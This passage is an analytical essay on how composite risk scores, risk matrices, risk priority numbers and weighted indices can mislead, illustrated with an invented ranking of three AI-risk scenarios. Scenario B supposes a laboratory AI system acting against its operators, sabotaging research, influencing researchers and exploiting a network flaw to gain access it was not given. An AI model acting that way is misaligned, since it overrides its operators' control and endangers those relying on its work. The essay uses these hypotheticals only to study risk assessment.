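If one scenario rates at least as high as another on every factor, and higher on at least one, it has the higher sum and product whatever numbers label the ratings. No pair in the example meets this condition. A rates higher than B on access and lower on everything else, while C rates higher than B on access and higher than A on autonomy and weakness of safeguards. Ranking any two of the scenarios therefore requires some claim about the size of the steps between ratings or the importance of the factors.

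If a rater assumes that a 4 on one factor is as bad as a 4 on another, ranking by the median gives the same order however the ratings are relabelled, as Stevens pointed out for ordinal data in general. B's two middle ratings are 4 and 5, A's are 3 and 4, and C's are both 3, so the order is always B, A, C. NVIDIA's rule of taking the highest rating passes this test too. But a rule that passes may still not be sensible, since the median puts B first by ignoring its rating of 1 for access, which may be the most important fact about a closed laboratory.

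### How strictly to apply the test

Stevens was more relaxed about this than many people who cite him. He wrote that, strictly, nobody should calculate averages from ordinal ratings, but that doing so often "leads to fruitful results" and that outlawing it would probably serve no good purpose. The error depends on how unequal the steps between ratings are. Velleman and Wilkinson went further in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, where they objected to using Stevens's four scale types to choose statistics. They argued that people who do this have never dealt with the classical criticisms and ignore decades of developments in data analysis.

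Krisper takes the strict view that the numbers on an ordinal scale are placeholders for words, and he argues that nobody would try to multiply "high risk" by "low severity".

The relaxed view is reasonable when somebody can check the results. A psychologist who averages ordinal answers to a questionnaire can see whether the average predicts how people behave, and if it does, the unequal steps evidently didn't matter much. Nobody can do this yet for scenario B. There is little reason to trust a ranking that depends on the labels when there are no outcomes to test it against.

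### Risk matrices

The most detailed work on this problem concerns risk matrices, which are grids of likelihood against severity. Their cells are usually green for low risk, yellow for medium and red for high. Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) studies when these colours agree with risk calculated as probability times severity. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a guide for project managers, sets out Cox's three conditions.

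- **Weak consistency.** Every hazard in a red cell has a higher calculated risk than every hazard in a green cell.
- **Betweenness.** A small increase in probability and severity can't take a hazard straight from green to red.
- **Consistent colouring.** Hazards with the same calculated risk get the same colour. No grid can fully achieve this, so Cox enforces it only for red and green.

These conditions rule out most colourings. For example, a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. Suppose two neighbouring cells both cover probabilities from 0.5 to 1, one for severities just below 0.5 and the other for severities just above. A hazard in the first cell with a probability of 0.9 and a severity of 0.45 has a risk of about 0.41. A hazard in the second with a probability and severity of 0.55 has a risk of only 0.30. If the first cell were green and the second red, the matrix would rate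 the smaller risk higher.

For a four-by-four grid with equal steps and three colours, only one colouring meets all three conditions. The left column and bottom row are green, the four cells in the top right are red, and the rest are yellow. This colouring only just meets the conditions, because the lowest risk in a red cell (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25) equals the highest in a green cell (0.25 × 1 = 0.25).

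Even in this matrix, a yellow hazard can have a lower risk than a green one. A hazard with a probability of 0.24 and the maximum severity of 1 is green, with a risk of 0.24. One with a probability and severity of 0.26 is yellow, with a risk of 0.07. The bottom row contains every hazard with a probability below 25%, so a catastrophe with a 20% chance gets the same colour as a trivial fault. A team that worries about rare disasters would need unequal steps on the axes, with several levels for small probabilities.

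Cox found that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Many pairs get the same colour, and many others are in cells whose ranges of risk overlap.

### When severe hazards are rare

Cox's most serious result concerns hazards whose frequency falls as their severity rises. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe his example, a two-by-two matrix in which frequency equals a constant minus severity. If the constant is 0.75 and "high" starts at 0.5 on both axes, a hazard with a severity of 0.6 has a frequency of 0.15. Only its severity is high, so the matrix rates it medium, and its risk (frequency times severity) is 0.09. A hazard with a severity of 0.35 has a frequency of 0.40. Both values are low, so the matrix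 rates it low, but its risk is higher, at 0.14.

With these numbers, the matrix ranks every such pair in the wrong order, because every hazard in the low cell has a risk above 0.125 and every hazard in the medium cells has a risk below it. Someone who always treated the medium hazard as the more serious would be wrong every time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases.

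Vatanpour and colleagues expect this pattern to be common, because organisations work hardest to prevent the worst events and so make them rarer. Something similar could happen with AI if developers restrict their most capable systems most tightly, as in scenario B.

They then tested Cox's concern on 12 infections that patients could catch from blood transfusions, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The correlation between severity and frequency was −0.81, so the data were a good test for reversals. They found none among the real infections. The matrix separated low risks from medium ones correctly, although the low band covered a thousandfold range, from 0.003 to 3.

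To produce a reversal, Vatanpour and colleagues had to fit a curve to the data and generate four imaginary infections from it. Two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, fell in the medium band, while TT virus, a real infection with a higher risk, fell in the low band. Realistic hazards could therefore produce Cox's result, but the study gives little reason to expect reversals everywhere. The researchers recommended keeping matrices as a starting point for discussion but not using them to make the decision.

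An experiment could settle whether people who use a matrix make better decisions, which neither the theory nor the blood data can do. It would give some people a matrix and others the underlying figures, then compare their choices. Cox wrote in 2008 that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions, and Krisper still described the evidence in their favour as little to none in a 2021 review.

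### A matrix with defined categories

Weather forecasters have a version of the risk matrix that avoids several of these problems. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) illustrates it with heavy rain in Sydney. The severity categories are more than 100, 150 and 200 millimetres in 24 hours. The likelihood categories are under 10% (unlikely), 10% to 40% (possible), 40% to 70% (likely) and 70% or more (very likely). The forecaster picks a likelihood for each amount of rain, and the most serious colour among the chosen cells becomes the warning. Nobody multiplies ratings, and two forecasters with the same probabilities issue the same warning.

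The categories deliberately overlap, so "more than 100 millimetres" includes "more than 200". Taggart and Wilke show that if the categories were separate, a more threatening forecast could produce a weaker warning. Suppose one forecast gives a 9% chance to each of the three separate categories. Each is "unlikely", so there is no warning. Another forecast gives an 11% chance to the mildest category and no chance to the others, which produces a yellow warning. The first forecast is more threatening because it implies a 27% chance of more than 100 millimetres, against 11% for the second.

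AI risk analysts can make the same mistake without using a matrix. If they split one danger into many narrow scenarios and rate each separately, every scenario may look unlikely even when the danger as a whole is not.

### Compressed ranges and band edges

Krisper lists 24 problems with risk matrices, and several apply to any score built from ratings. The most important is range compression, in which very different quantities get similar ratings. NVIDIA's frequency scale runs from 1 ("very low") to 4 ("high"). If one failure happens in one session in ten and another in one session in a million, the first is 100,000 times as frequent, but its frequency rating can be at most four times as large. Vague definitions make this worse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety documents, gave NVIDIA 0% on how precisely it defines its method, because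 it is unclear how the company arrives at each rating.

Compression can also reverse a ranking. In an example from Krisper, a car leaks half a litre of oil every week, and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. On his scales, the car gets a 2 for impact and a 3 for frequency, so its score is 2 × 3 = 6. The plane gets a 4 for impact and a 1 for frequency, so its score is 4 × 1 = 4. But the plane leaks 200 litres a year and the car only 26. (Krisper mistakenly gives the car's total as about 100 litres, but the ranking is wrong with either figure.) The impact scale has no level above "more than 10 litres", so a leak of 100 litres gets the same rating as one of 11.

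Band edges cause the opposite problem by turning a small difference into a large one. The Business Services Organisation (2026), which supports health and social care in Northern Ireland, has a matrix that multiplies two ratings from 1 to 5. Scores from 8 to 12 are high, and those from 15 to 25 are extreme. A catastrophic event (5) that someone considers unlikely (2) scores 10, which is high. If a colleague considers it possible (3), it scores 15, which is extreme. Two people who almost agree about the likelihood could therefore prompt different responses.

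The same matrix scores a rare catastrophe 5 × 1 = 5 (moderate) and a likely minor event 2 × 4 = 8 (high). That order could be right if catastrophes are only a little worse than minor events, or if "rare" means almost never. If the levels were labelled 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead, both events would score 16. A reader can't tell from the table which view of catastrophes the organisation holds.

### The risk priority number

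Engineers have long argued about the risk priority number, a score used in failure mode and effects analysis, which is a method for listing the ways a product or process can fail. For each failure, engineers rate severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then multiply the ratings to get a score between 1 and 1,000.

Only 120 different scores are possible, as Quality Digest points out, so the scale cannot give hundreds of failures different scores, although its range suggests it could. There are 1,000 combinations of ratings, and up to 24 of them produce the same score. The gaps are widest at the top, where the three highest scores are 1,000, 900 and 810.

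Failures that differ in important ways can get the same score. A failure rated 10 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 2 for detection scores 120, and so does one rated 2 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 10 for detection. The first could kill someone, although inspectors will probably catch it, while the second is a minor nuisance that they will probably miss. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) called the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective".

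In 2019, the US and German car industry groups AIAG and VDA replaced the risk priority number in their joint handbook with action priorities. A table assigns each combination of ratings a high, medium or low priority, emphasising severity most, then occurrence, then detection. Relabelling the rating levels does not change the priorities, because the ratings are not multiplied. The table's designers still have to decide how much severity matters, but readers can look up any combination and object to the priority it receives.

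Other methods also start from order alone. Franceschini and Galetto (2001), in *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes*, ranked failures without turning qualitative ratings into artificial numbers. For AI harms, *AI Harmonics* (2025) builds on an index that researchers first devised for cyber risks when only the order of their severity was known.

The risk priority number is still used. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues, 2026) applied it to proton therapy, a cancer treatment. Experts rated 44 possible failures, first with no checks on individual patients' treatment plans and then with each of three kinds of check. Checks based on the machine's log files reduced the total score by 40.3%, physical measurements by 34.7% and an independent dose calculation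 by 8.5%.

These percentages make sense only if the ratings are on ratio scales. If a check lowers a detection rating from 8 to 4, the risk priority number falls by 50%. If the levels were instead labeled 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the same check would lower the rating from 128 to 8, and the risk priority number would fall by 94%. Emert and colleagues list ordinal arithmetic among the method's limitations and warn readers not to treat the results as calibrated estimates of clinical risk.

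They recommend combining the three checks and using each where it works best. This recommendation is more convincing than the percentages because it is based on which failures each check can catch. For instance, an independent calculation can reveal an error in the planned dose, while a log file can reveal a fault in how the machine delivered it. The gap of 5.6 percentage points between log files and measurements is not a good reason to choose one over the other.

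### Ratings as rough logarithms

Arithmetic on ratings can be sound if the steps have a known size. If each step on a scale means ten times as much of some quantity, the rating is a rough logarithm of that quantity, and adding two ratings is equivalent to multiplying the two quantities. A score built this way should add its ratings, even if the risk is the product of those quantities.

The transfusion data provide a good test. Vatanpour and colleagues used six frequency levels, most of them ten times the one below, and gave the five severity levels values from 10 to 100,000. If we number the levels from 1, we can compare the sum and product of those numbers with the calculated risk. Here are five of the 12 infections.

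| Infection | Calculated risk | Severity rating | Frequency rating | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cytomegalovirus | 40 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| TT virus | 3 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| HIV | 0.1 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Hepatitis B | 0.01 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Hepatitis C | 0.004 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The sum ranks these infections, and all 12 apart from ties, in order of calculated risk. The product puts hepatitis B above HIV, although hepatitis B's calculated risk is a tenth as large, and gives hepatitis B the same score as TT virus, whose risk is 300 times as large. The severity values are judgements, so these rankings don't prove that the calculated risks are right. But if someone accepts those values, the ratings keep their meaning when they are added and lose it when they are multiplied.

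The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, uses a similar approach. According to Krisper, engineers add roughly logarithmic ratings for severity, exposure and controllability, and the sum determines how demanding the safety requirements are. But the steps between ratings aren't equal. The second exposure level covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, the third covers those that happen at least monthly, and the fourth covers those that happen on almost every drive. For someone who drives daily, the last step could be a factor of 30, while the one before it might be only three or four. This matters when a sum is near the boundary between two requirement levels, because Krisper estimates that dropping from the strictest level to the next can halve the development effort.

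Even an ideal logarithmic scale is coarse. If two factors are each rated in tenfold steps, two hazards with the same sum can differ in risk by almost a hundredfold, because each factor could be near the top or the bottom of its level. A one-point difference between sums is therefore weak evidence that one hazard is riskier than the other, while a difference of four or five points is strong evidence.

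The four ratings in the invented example are not based on such quantities. An analyst could supply some by tying access to the number of outside systems the AI can reach, autonomy to the hours it works between human checks, and weakness of safeguards to the share of attacks that succeed. B's lead of 15 to 14 over A would then have a definite size. It would still measure risk only if harm grew in proportion to systems times hours times the share of attacks that succeed, and nobody has shown that it does.

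## Weights, and the choice between adding and multiplying

Even if every step on a rating scale were the same size, the people who build a score would still have to choose weights and a combination rule. The weights set how many points on one factor equal a point on another. The combination rule determines whether a high rating on one factor can make up for a low rating on another. Depending on these choices, any of the three scenarios in the invented example can rank first.

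### Weights as exchange rates

In a weighted sum, the weights determine how much of one factor offsets a point of another, though people usually read them as statements of importance. With equal weights of 0.25, scenario A (criminals misuse a cyber agent) scores 3.5, scenario B (a laboratory system acts against its operators) scores 3.75, and scenario C (institutions depend on AI they can't check) scores 3.25. A point of access then counts as much as a point of autonomy, so if a developer cut a system's access by a point and raised its autonomy by a point, the score would stay the same.

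Now suppose an analyst thinks access matters more and gives it a weight of 0.4, leaving 0.2 for each of the others. A point of access is now worth two points of autonomy. A's score rises to 3.8, while B and C both score 3.2, so B goes from first to joint last. A much smaller change is enough for A to take the lead from B. If the other three factors share the remaining weight equally, the weight for access only has to pass about 0.29.

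Few people choose weights by thinking about exchange rates. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, describe a common method in which experts divide 100 tokens among the factors by importance. The formula then uses these judgements of importance as exchange rates. An expert who gives 40 tokens to access and 20 to autonomy may never have considered whether two extra points of autonomy should cancel out a one-point drop in access. It would be better to ask experts this directly. Some might answer that no amount of autonomy could make up for a lack of access, which would be a reason not to add the ratings.

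### Stated weight and actual influence

A weight doesn't show how much a factor affects the ranking either, because that also depends on how much the ratings vary. Each independent factor adds its squared weight times its squared standard deviation to the variance of the score. If two such factors have equal weights but standard deviations of 3 and 1, the first accounts for 90% of their combined contribution. A factor with the same rating for every item has no effect on the ranking. In *CORTEX*, for example, the five ratings of the setting carry 65% of the weight, but they are the same for every vulnerability in one deployment, so they can't change the order of those vulnerabilities.

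The analyst could equalise the two factors' influence by giving the less variable one three times the weight. But one point of that factor would then count as much as three points of the other, which may be a trade-off nobody wants. One set of weights generally can't control both how points trade off and how much each factor influences the score.

Real factors are rarely independent, so Paruolo and colleagues use a more general measure of influence. They estimate how much of an index's variance would disappear, on average, if one factor stopped varying. They applied it to six indices, and the table gives some of the results for four.

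| Index | Factor | Stated weight | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times Higher Education Supplement university ranking, 2008 | Opinion of academics | 40% | 81% |
| | Opinion of employers | 10% | 54% |
| | Ratio of teachers to students | 20% | 21% |
| Human Development Index, 2009 | Life expectancy | 33% | 80% |
| | Enrolment in education | 11% | 81% |
| Index of African Governance | Rule of law and corruption | 20% | 76% |
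| | Human development | 20% | 50% |
| Sustainable Society Index | Sustainable use of resources | 29% | 64% |
| | Sustainable world | 29% | 6% |

The influence figures for an index can add up to more than 100% because factors that rise and fall together account for some of the same variance.

The university ranking gave the ratio of teachers to students, its main measure of teaching, twice the weight of employers' opinions, but the ratio had less than half the influence. In the Human Development Index, enrolment had a third of the weight of life expectancy and about the same influence. The four factors in that index have correlations of 0.70 to 0.81 with one another, so ranking countries by any one of them gives roughly the same order. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, by contrast, some components have strong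 negative correlations with one another, so one of them can have 29% of the weight and hardly affect the result.

Choosing better weights cannot always fix this. Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would give each factor its intended influence in five of the indices. For the Sustainable Society Index, a weight of 0.41 for "sustainable world" and 0.16 for "sustainable use of resources" would have worked. The other four would each have needed at least one negative weight, so that a university or country would lose points for doing better on some factor.

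A factor's influence describes only its effect within a particular list, so it isn't a true measure of the factor's importance. Suppose every AI agent in a bank can make payments without approval. Access then has no influence on the ranking of the agents, yet removing that access might be the best way to make all of them safer. Exchange rates don't depend on the list, and they matter more than influence when someone compares a score with a fixed cut-off. If a developer publishes only the weights, readers have to guess each factor's influence.

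### Factors that overlap

When two factors overlap, a score can count the same thing twice. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, giving each equal weight. All three have the same variance, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications. The squared correlation between a person's total score and their teaching is 0.66, against 0.23 for publications. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts nearly three times as much as publications.

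Capability and autonomy may overlap in a similar way, since developers have more reason to let a system work alone if it is good at the task. Suppose an analyst decides that the two ratings mostly measure the same property and replaces them with their average. With three equally weighted factors, A totals 3 + 5 + 3 = 11, while B totals 5 + 1 + 4 = 10 and C totals 3 + 3 + 4 = 10. B loses its lead because its two ratings of 5 now count as one. If the analyst instead drops capability and keeps autonomy, all three scenarios total 10.

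Two correlated factors can both belong in a risk score if changing either one alone would change the danger. Hot weather and dry ground often occur together, but each makes a bush fire worse, so a fire rating can reasonably include both. Capability and autonomy also pass this test, because a model that can delete files is more dangerous when nobody has to approve the deletion. Double counting is more likely to come from how people assign the ratings. If the capability rating comes from a test of how long a system can work unaided, for instance, it already includes some of what the autonomy rating is supposed to measure.

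### What each combination rule assumes

Averaging ratings allows compensation: a high rating on one factor can offset a low rating on another. Other rules allow less compensation or none. The table compares four rules on the invented example, with equal weights. The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product, so both rank the scenarios in the same order.

| Scenario | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest rating | Highest rating |
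|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Criminals misuse a cyber agent | 3.50 | 3.31 | 2 | 5 |
| B. Laboratory system acts against its operators | 3.75 | 3.16 | 1 | 5 |
| C. Institutions depend on AI they cannot check | 3.25 | 3.22 | 3 | 4 |

B ranks first by average, A by geometric mean and C by lowest rating, while A and B tie for first by highest rating. The rankings differ because the methods reflect different assumptions about how harm happens.

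Averaging the ratings treats the factors as substitutes, which would be right if each factor added its own amount of harm, as separate leaks add to the water on a floor. Using the lowest rating as the score treats every factor as necessary, so the scarcest one sets the limit. A fire needs fuel, heat and oxygen, and more fuel won't help if there is no oxygen. The geometric mean also treats every factor as necessary, since a zero on one makes the whole score zero, but above zero, doubling one rating makes up for halving another.

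Taking the highest rating implies that any one factor is enough. This is hard to believe as a claim about what causes harm, at least for these four factors, because a pocket calculator connected to every server in a hospital would get a 5 for access but do no harm. The rule makes more sense for deciding which products to review, which is how NVIDIA uses it, because one alarming property can be a good reason to look more closely.

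Scenario B, with its access rating of 1, shows why the claim about causes matters. If the feared harm is an attack on a power grid, the system needs some route to the grid, so the lowest rating describes the situation best and averaging wrongly ranks B first. But if the feared harm is sabotage of the laboratory's own research, the system may already have all the access it needs. Researchers who act on its advice could also spread its influence outside the laboratory, as Sienicki and Sienicki argued. And a highly capable system might exploit a flaw in the laboratory's network to gain access it was not given, so the rating of 1 may describe only its initial access.

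An analyst can build some of this into the rule. Suppose harm requires capability, autonomy, weak safeguards and a route to the outside world. The route can be either direct access or influence over people, so its rating is the higher of the two. If B has a 1 for direct access and gets an invented rating of 3 for influence over people, its route rating is 3. B's score, the lowest of 5, 5, 4 and 3, rises from 1 to 3, and B no longer comes last. The analyst still has to find out whether the route through people is real, which is the hard part and which no formula can do.

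### The Human Development Index changes its rule

In 2010, a widely used index switched from adding to multiplying, and economists argued about what the change meant. The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index (HDI) combines a country's life expectancy, schooling and income, after converting each to a scale from 0 to 1. If L, S and Y are the three converted values, the formulas that Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, sets side by side are

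old HDI = (L + S + Y) / 3

new HDI = (L × S × Y)^(1/3)

The new formula was meant to make it harder for a high value to offset a low one. Under the old formula, a country could make up for a fall in its life expectancy value with an equal rise in its income value, however short its people's lives already were. The new formula penalises uneven results. A country with three values of 0.5 scores 0.5 under both formulas, while one with values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 drops from 0.5 to about 0.36.

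But multiplying also changes the exchange rates and makes them vary by country. If L falls by 0.03 in an invented poor country with L = 0.6 and Y = 0.2, Y has to rise by 0.03 under the old formula to keep the HDI the same. Under the new formula, L × Y has to stay at 0.12, so Y only has to rise by about 0.011. In a rich country where both values are 0.9, the required rise is about 0.03 under either formula. Under the new formula, the poor country can therefore offset the same loss of life expectancy with roughly a third of the improvement in income that the rich country needs.

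Ravallion first circulated this objection in 2010 and published it in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012). He found that the new formula greatly reduced the weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones, that most users would not realise it, and that the formula valued extra schooling at many times its economic return. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* explains that any index combining income with life expectancy implies a price for a year of life. The Human Development Reports had never discussed that price explicitly.

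Two other critics, Easterly and Freschi, complained on a New York University blog that the new formula made Africa look much worse than it should. Rodríguez (2010), the index's head of research, answered in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* that people should judge a method by whether it makes sense, whichever region it favours. NYU DRI's reply, *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), held the data constant and showed that the change of formula alone caused a sizeable drop for countries with a low HDI, many of them in sub-Saharan Africa.

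Rodríguez was right about how to judge a method. A drop for poor countries isn't evidence of a mistake, because a rule that penalises uneven results will lower some countries more than others. Ravallion's objection is stronger because it meets Rodríguez's standard. What the formula implies about the value of a longer life would be a problem even if no country's rank had changed.

Looking only at each component's influence would have missed the problem. Paruolo and colleagues found that the three components of the 2010 HDI had similar influence, from 84% to 90%, and would also have been balanced under the old averaging rule. The exchange rates are also hard to fix. Ravallion proposed an alternative index, but *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, a later paper in the Review of Income and Wealth, found that his preferred type of index had more sensible trade-offs but less sensible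 rankings than the HDI.

The same thing happens to risk scores that multiply ratings. In scenario A, where access is 5 and capability is 4, a small change in access affects the geometric mean as much as a change in capability 4/5 = 0.8 times as large. In scenario B, where access is 1 and capability is 5, the change in capability would have to be 5 times as large. Both scenarios use equal weights, so a reader who saw only the weights would not know that the exchange rate differs more than sixfold.

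### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

After the attacks of September 2001, US agencies had to decide which ports, bridges and cities to protect. Several of their methods used the formula

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if someone attempts it, and consequence is the loss from a successful attack. This is a better starting point than multiplying ratings from 1 to 5. If the probabilities are right and the consequence is in dollars or lives, the product is an expected loss.

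Even so, Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, found serious faults in the formula. It leaves out correlations among the three terms, its results for separate targets can't simply be added up, and it doesn't show how to divide a budget among defences. His most important objection was that assigning a fixed probability to each attack ignores how attackers adapt, since they choose targets partly by looking at the defences.

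Brown and Cox (2011) give two examples in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. In the first, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail. He carries out the third, which makes the ranking wrong. In the second, the attacker isn't sure what will work, so he carries out whichever attack the defender ranks as most likely to succeed. Even a random ranking would then prove correct.

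Another of their examples doesn't require the attacker to see the ranking. An attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. (These plans are unrelated to the scenarios in the invented example.) A successful attack on an undefended target kills 1 million people. The defender can spend the whole budget on one target, cutting the deaths there to 100,000, or split it between the two, cutting the deaths to 200,000 at each.

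If the attacker knows only these probabilities, he will choose B. Concentrating the budget on B then saves an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000), compared with 480,000 (0.6 × 800,000) from splitting it, so the defender should concentrate on B.

Now suppose the attacker can find out first whether plan B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case he goes ahead. Otherwise he switches to plan A, which still has a 30% chance of success. Concentrating on B still saves 540,000 lives, but splitting the budget now saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000, so splitting is the better choice. The defender's initial estimates of success and loss are the same in both cases, but the best defence changes because it depends on what the attacker can learn, which the three terms don't include.

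Defenders of the formula, led by Ezell, called expected consequences a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the critics' methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't consider information they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

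That shows the formula can mislead, but not how often it does. A counterexample may not occur in practice, as with the blood transfusion data, where a reversal that was possible in theory didn't appear among the real infections. Brown and Cox give a better reason to doubt the formula, which is that nobody had shown it to produce better results than chance. An agency that spends billions based on a method should have to show that the method works.

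The US National Research Council studied the formula in practice in its *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). The council approved of the three terms as a way to break a risk into parts. But it concluded that multiplying them was "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism, because the terms depend on one another and a choice that affects one can change the others.

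The council judged the same product near the state of the art for natural hazards. For a flood, threat is how often the river reaches a given flow, vulnerability is the chance that the levee fails at the resulting water level, and consequence is the damage that follows. Engineers can estimate each term from records and physical models, then compare the results with real floods. The river's flow also doesn't depend on which levee is weakest, whereas an attacker can choose the weakest target. The council still noted a feedback, in which better flood protection encourages people to build on the flood plain and so raises the damage when a flood comes.

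The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used a version of the formula to help distribute homeland security grants. It set vulnerability to 1.0 for every applicant, partly because it had too few staff to assess them all. This removed the term from the calculation. In most programmes, FEMA gave threat 20% of the weight and consequence 80%. In some, it cut threat to 10% to make the results less dependent on guesses about terrorists.

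Both decisions had understandable reasons, but population dominated the consequence term, so the formula came close to ranking places by population. The National Research Council recommended that FEMA say so openly. A grant formula based on population may be defensible, but people would argue about it differently if they knew it was based on population.

The council also advised the department against combining terrorism and natural disasters in a single indicator, because it thought the results were likely to be inaccurate or misleading. It preferred comparisons that keep each kind of harm in its own units. The advice also applies to the invented example. In scenario A, criminals can move to whichever AI agent has the weakest safeguards, so one agent's safeguards rating may be a poor measure of the total danger. Scenario C has no attacker, so one formula is unlikely to suit both scenarios.

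### When equal weights are good enough

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes found that sums with equal weights often predict outcomes nearly as well as sums with weights fitted to the data. If so, analysts may be wasting their time arguing over whether to give access a weight of 0.25 or 0.4.

A short calculation shows why weights can matter so little. If two factors have equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.5, a score that weights them equally has a correlation of 0.98 with a score that gives one factor twice the weight of the other. Even if the factors are uncorrelated, the two scores have a correlation of 0.95. Weights fitted to only a few cases will also partly reflect accidents in the data, an error that equal weights avoid.

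But the defence holds only if the analyst chooses factors that bear on the outcome and knows in which direction each one works. The factors also need comparable units, or the most variable one will dominate the score. Finally, adding them has to be a reasonable approximation, which it isn't if one factor is necessary for the outcome.

The two scores also agree more closely when the factors aren't negatively correlated. If the factors' correlation is −0.9, the scores in the calculation above have a correlation of only 0.57. The invented example is close to this case, since the access ratings for A, B and C are 5, 1 and 3, while the autonomy ratings are 2, 5 and 3. Real AI systems could show the same pattern if developers keep their most autonomous systems away from outside networks.

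Most importantly, Dawes could show that equal weights worked because he checked his models against known outcomes, such as how well graduate students went on to do. Nobody has a list of laboratory systems that did and didn't turn against their operators. Equal weights may still be a sensible convention for scenario B because they are easy to understand and hard to manipulate, but Dawes's results are not evidence that the resulting score predicts anything.

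### Varying the weights and the rule

Without outcome data, analysts can still test how much a result depends on their own choices. The 2008 *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends recalculating an index under different reasonable weights and combination rules and reporting how the ranks change. A fuller analysis also includes leaving out individual factors and treating missing data in different ways.

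The National Research Council's review describes a case in which analysts skipped this step. The Department of Homeland Security had averaged experts' weighted scores for fences, gates, guards and other protections to produce an index for a group of buildings. In a demonstration with hypothetical figures for central Chicago, extra security raised the index from 52.48 to 68.78, which the department described as a 31.06% decrease in vulnerability. The council couldn't tell what had fallen by 31.06%. It also noted that if each figure were accurate only to within 20%, the first could be 63 and the second 55, which would reverse the result.

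In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) proposes reporting an AI capability score as a range. The paper starts from a framework by Hendrycks and colleagues that judges how close AI systems are to general intelligence by testing them in ten areas, such as reasoning, mathematics and memory, each weighted 10%. Reynolds argues that equal weights are not neutral, because they amount to a strong claim that all ten areas matter equally.

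His alternative weights are based on how closely each ability correlates with general intelligence in people and on a judgement about which abilities support the rest. He varies the share of the first source from 60% to 90% and reports the lowest and highest scores alongside the equal-weight score. In an invented example, a system scores 58% with equal weights and between 52% and 61% with his. A gap of more than 10 points would indicate that the system has a very uneven set of abilities, while a gap of less than 5 would suggest that equal weights did no harm.

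Reporting both figures is a clear improvement on a single percentage, but the range covers only part of the uncertainty, because it varies the balance between two sources of weights while still adding up scores for the same ten areas. Reynolds argues that a system with no long-term memory lacks something essential to general intelligence. Yet his illustrative weights give memory storage only 7%, so a system without it would lose 7 points, compared with 10 under equal weights. Changing the weights can't solve this, because when scores are added, strength in other areas can still make up for a missing essential ability.

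Reynolds uses a geometric mean for a separate score of how stable a system's abilities are. Component scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.55 under that rule, compared with an average of 0.67, because the weak component counts for more. Applying both rules to the main score would help show readers how much it depends on the choice of rule.

The invented example is small enough to test both the weights and the choice between adding and multiplying. The table uses equal weights, then gives each factor in turn a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each.

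| Factor with double weight | Order by average | Order by geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | B, A, C | A, C, B |
| Capability | B, A, C | B, A, C |
| Autonomy | B, then A and C tied | B, C, A |
| Access to real systems | A, then B and C tied | A, C, B |
| Weakness of safeguards | B, then A and C tied | C, B, A |

Using the lowest rating ranks the scenarios C, A, B, and using the highest puts A and B in a tie ahead of C. Across all 12 versions, B comes first on its own in six, A in three and C in two. Every scenario comes last in at least one version, so all three have ranks ranging from 1 to 3. Readers given only B's average of 3.75 would not see this.

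B's six wins depend on which versions the analyst chose to run, so they don't mean that B has a 50% chance of being the greatest risk. Ten of the 12 versions use an average or a geometric mean. Someone who thought every factor was necessary would have had good reason to leave out the averages, which produced four of B's wins.

The exercise is more useful for ruling scenarios out. Suppose the team adds scenario D, in which an office spelling checker introduces errors, and rates it 2, 1, 1 and 2. None of these ratings is higher than the matching rating for A, B or C, so D comes last or joint last in every version. A team that accepts the ratings can set D aside. To choose among the other three, it would do better to investigate whether a system without outside access could still cause serious harm, because B's position depends mainly on the answer.

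## Why a score is not a probability

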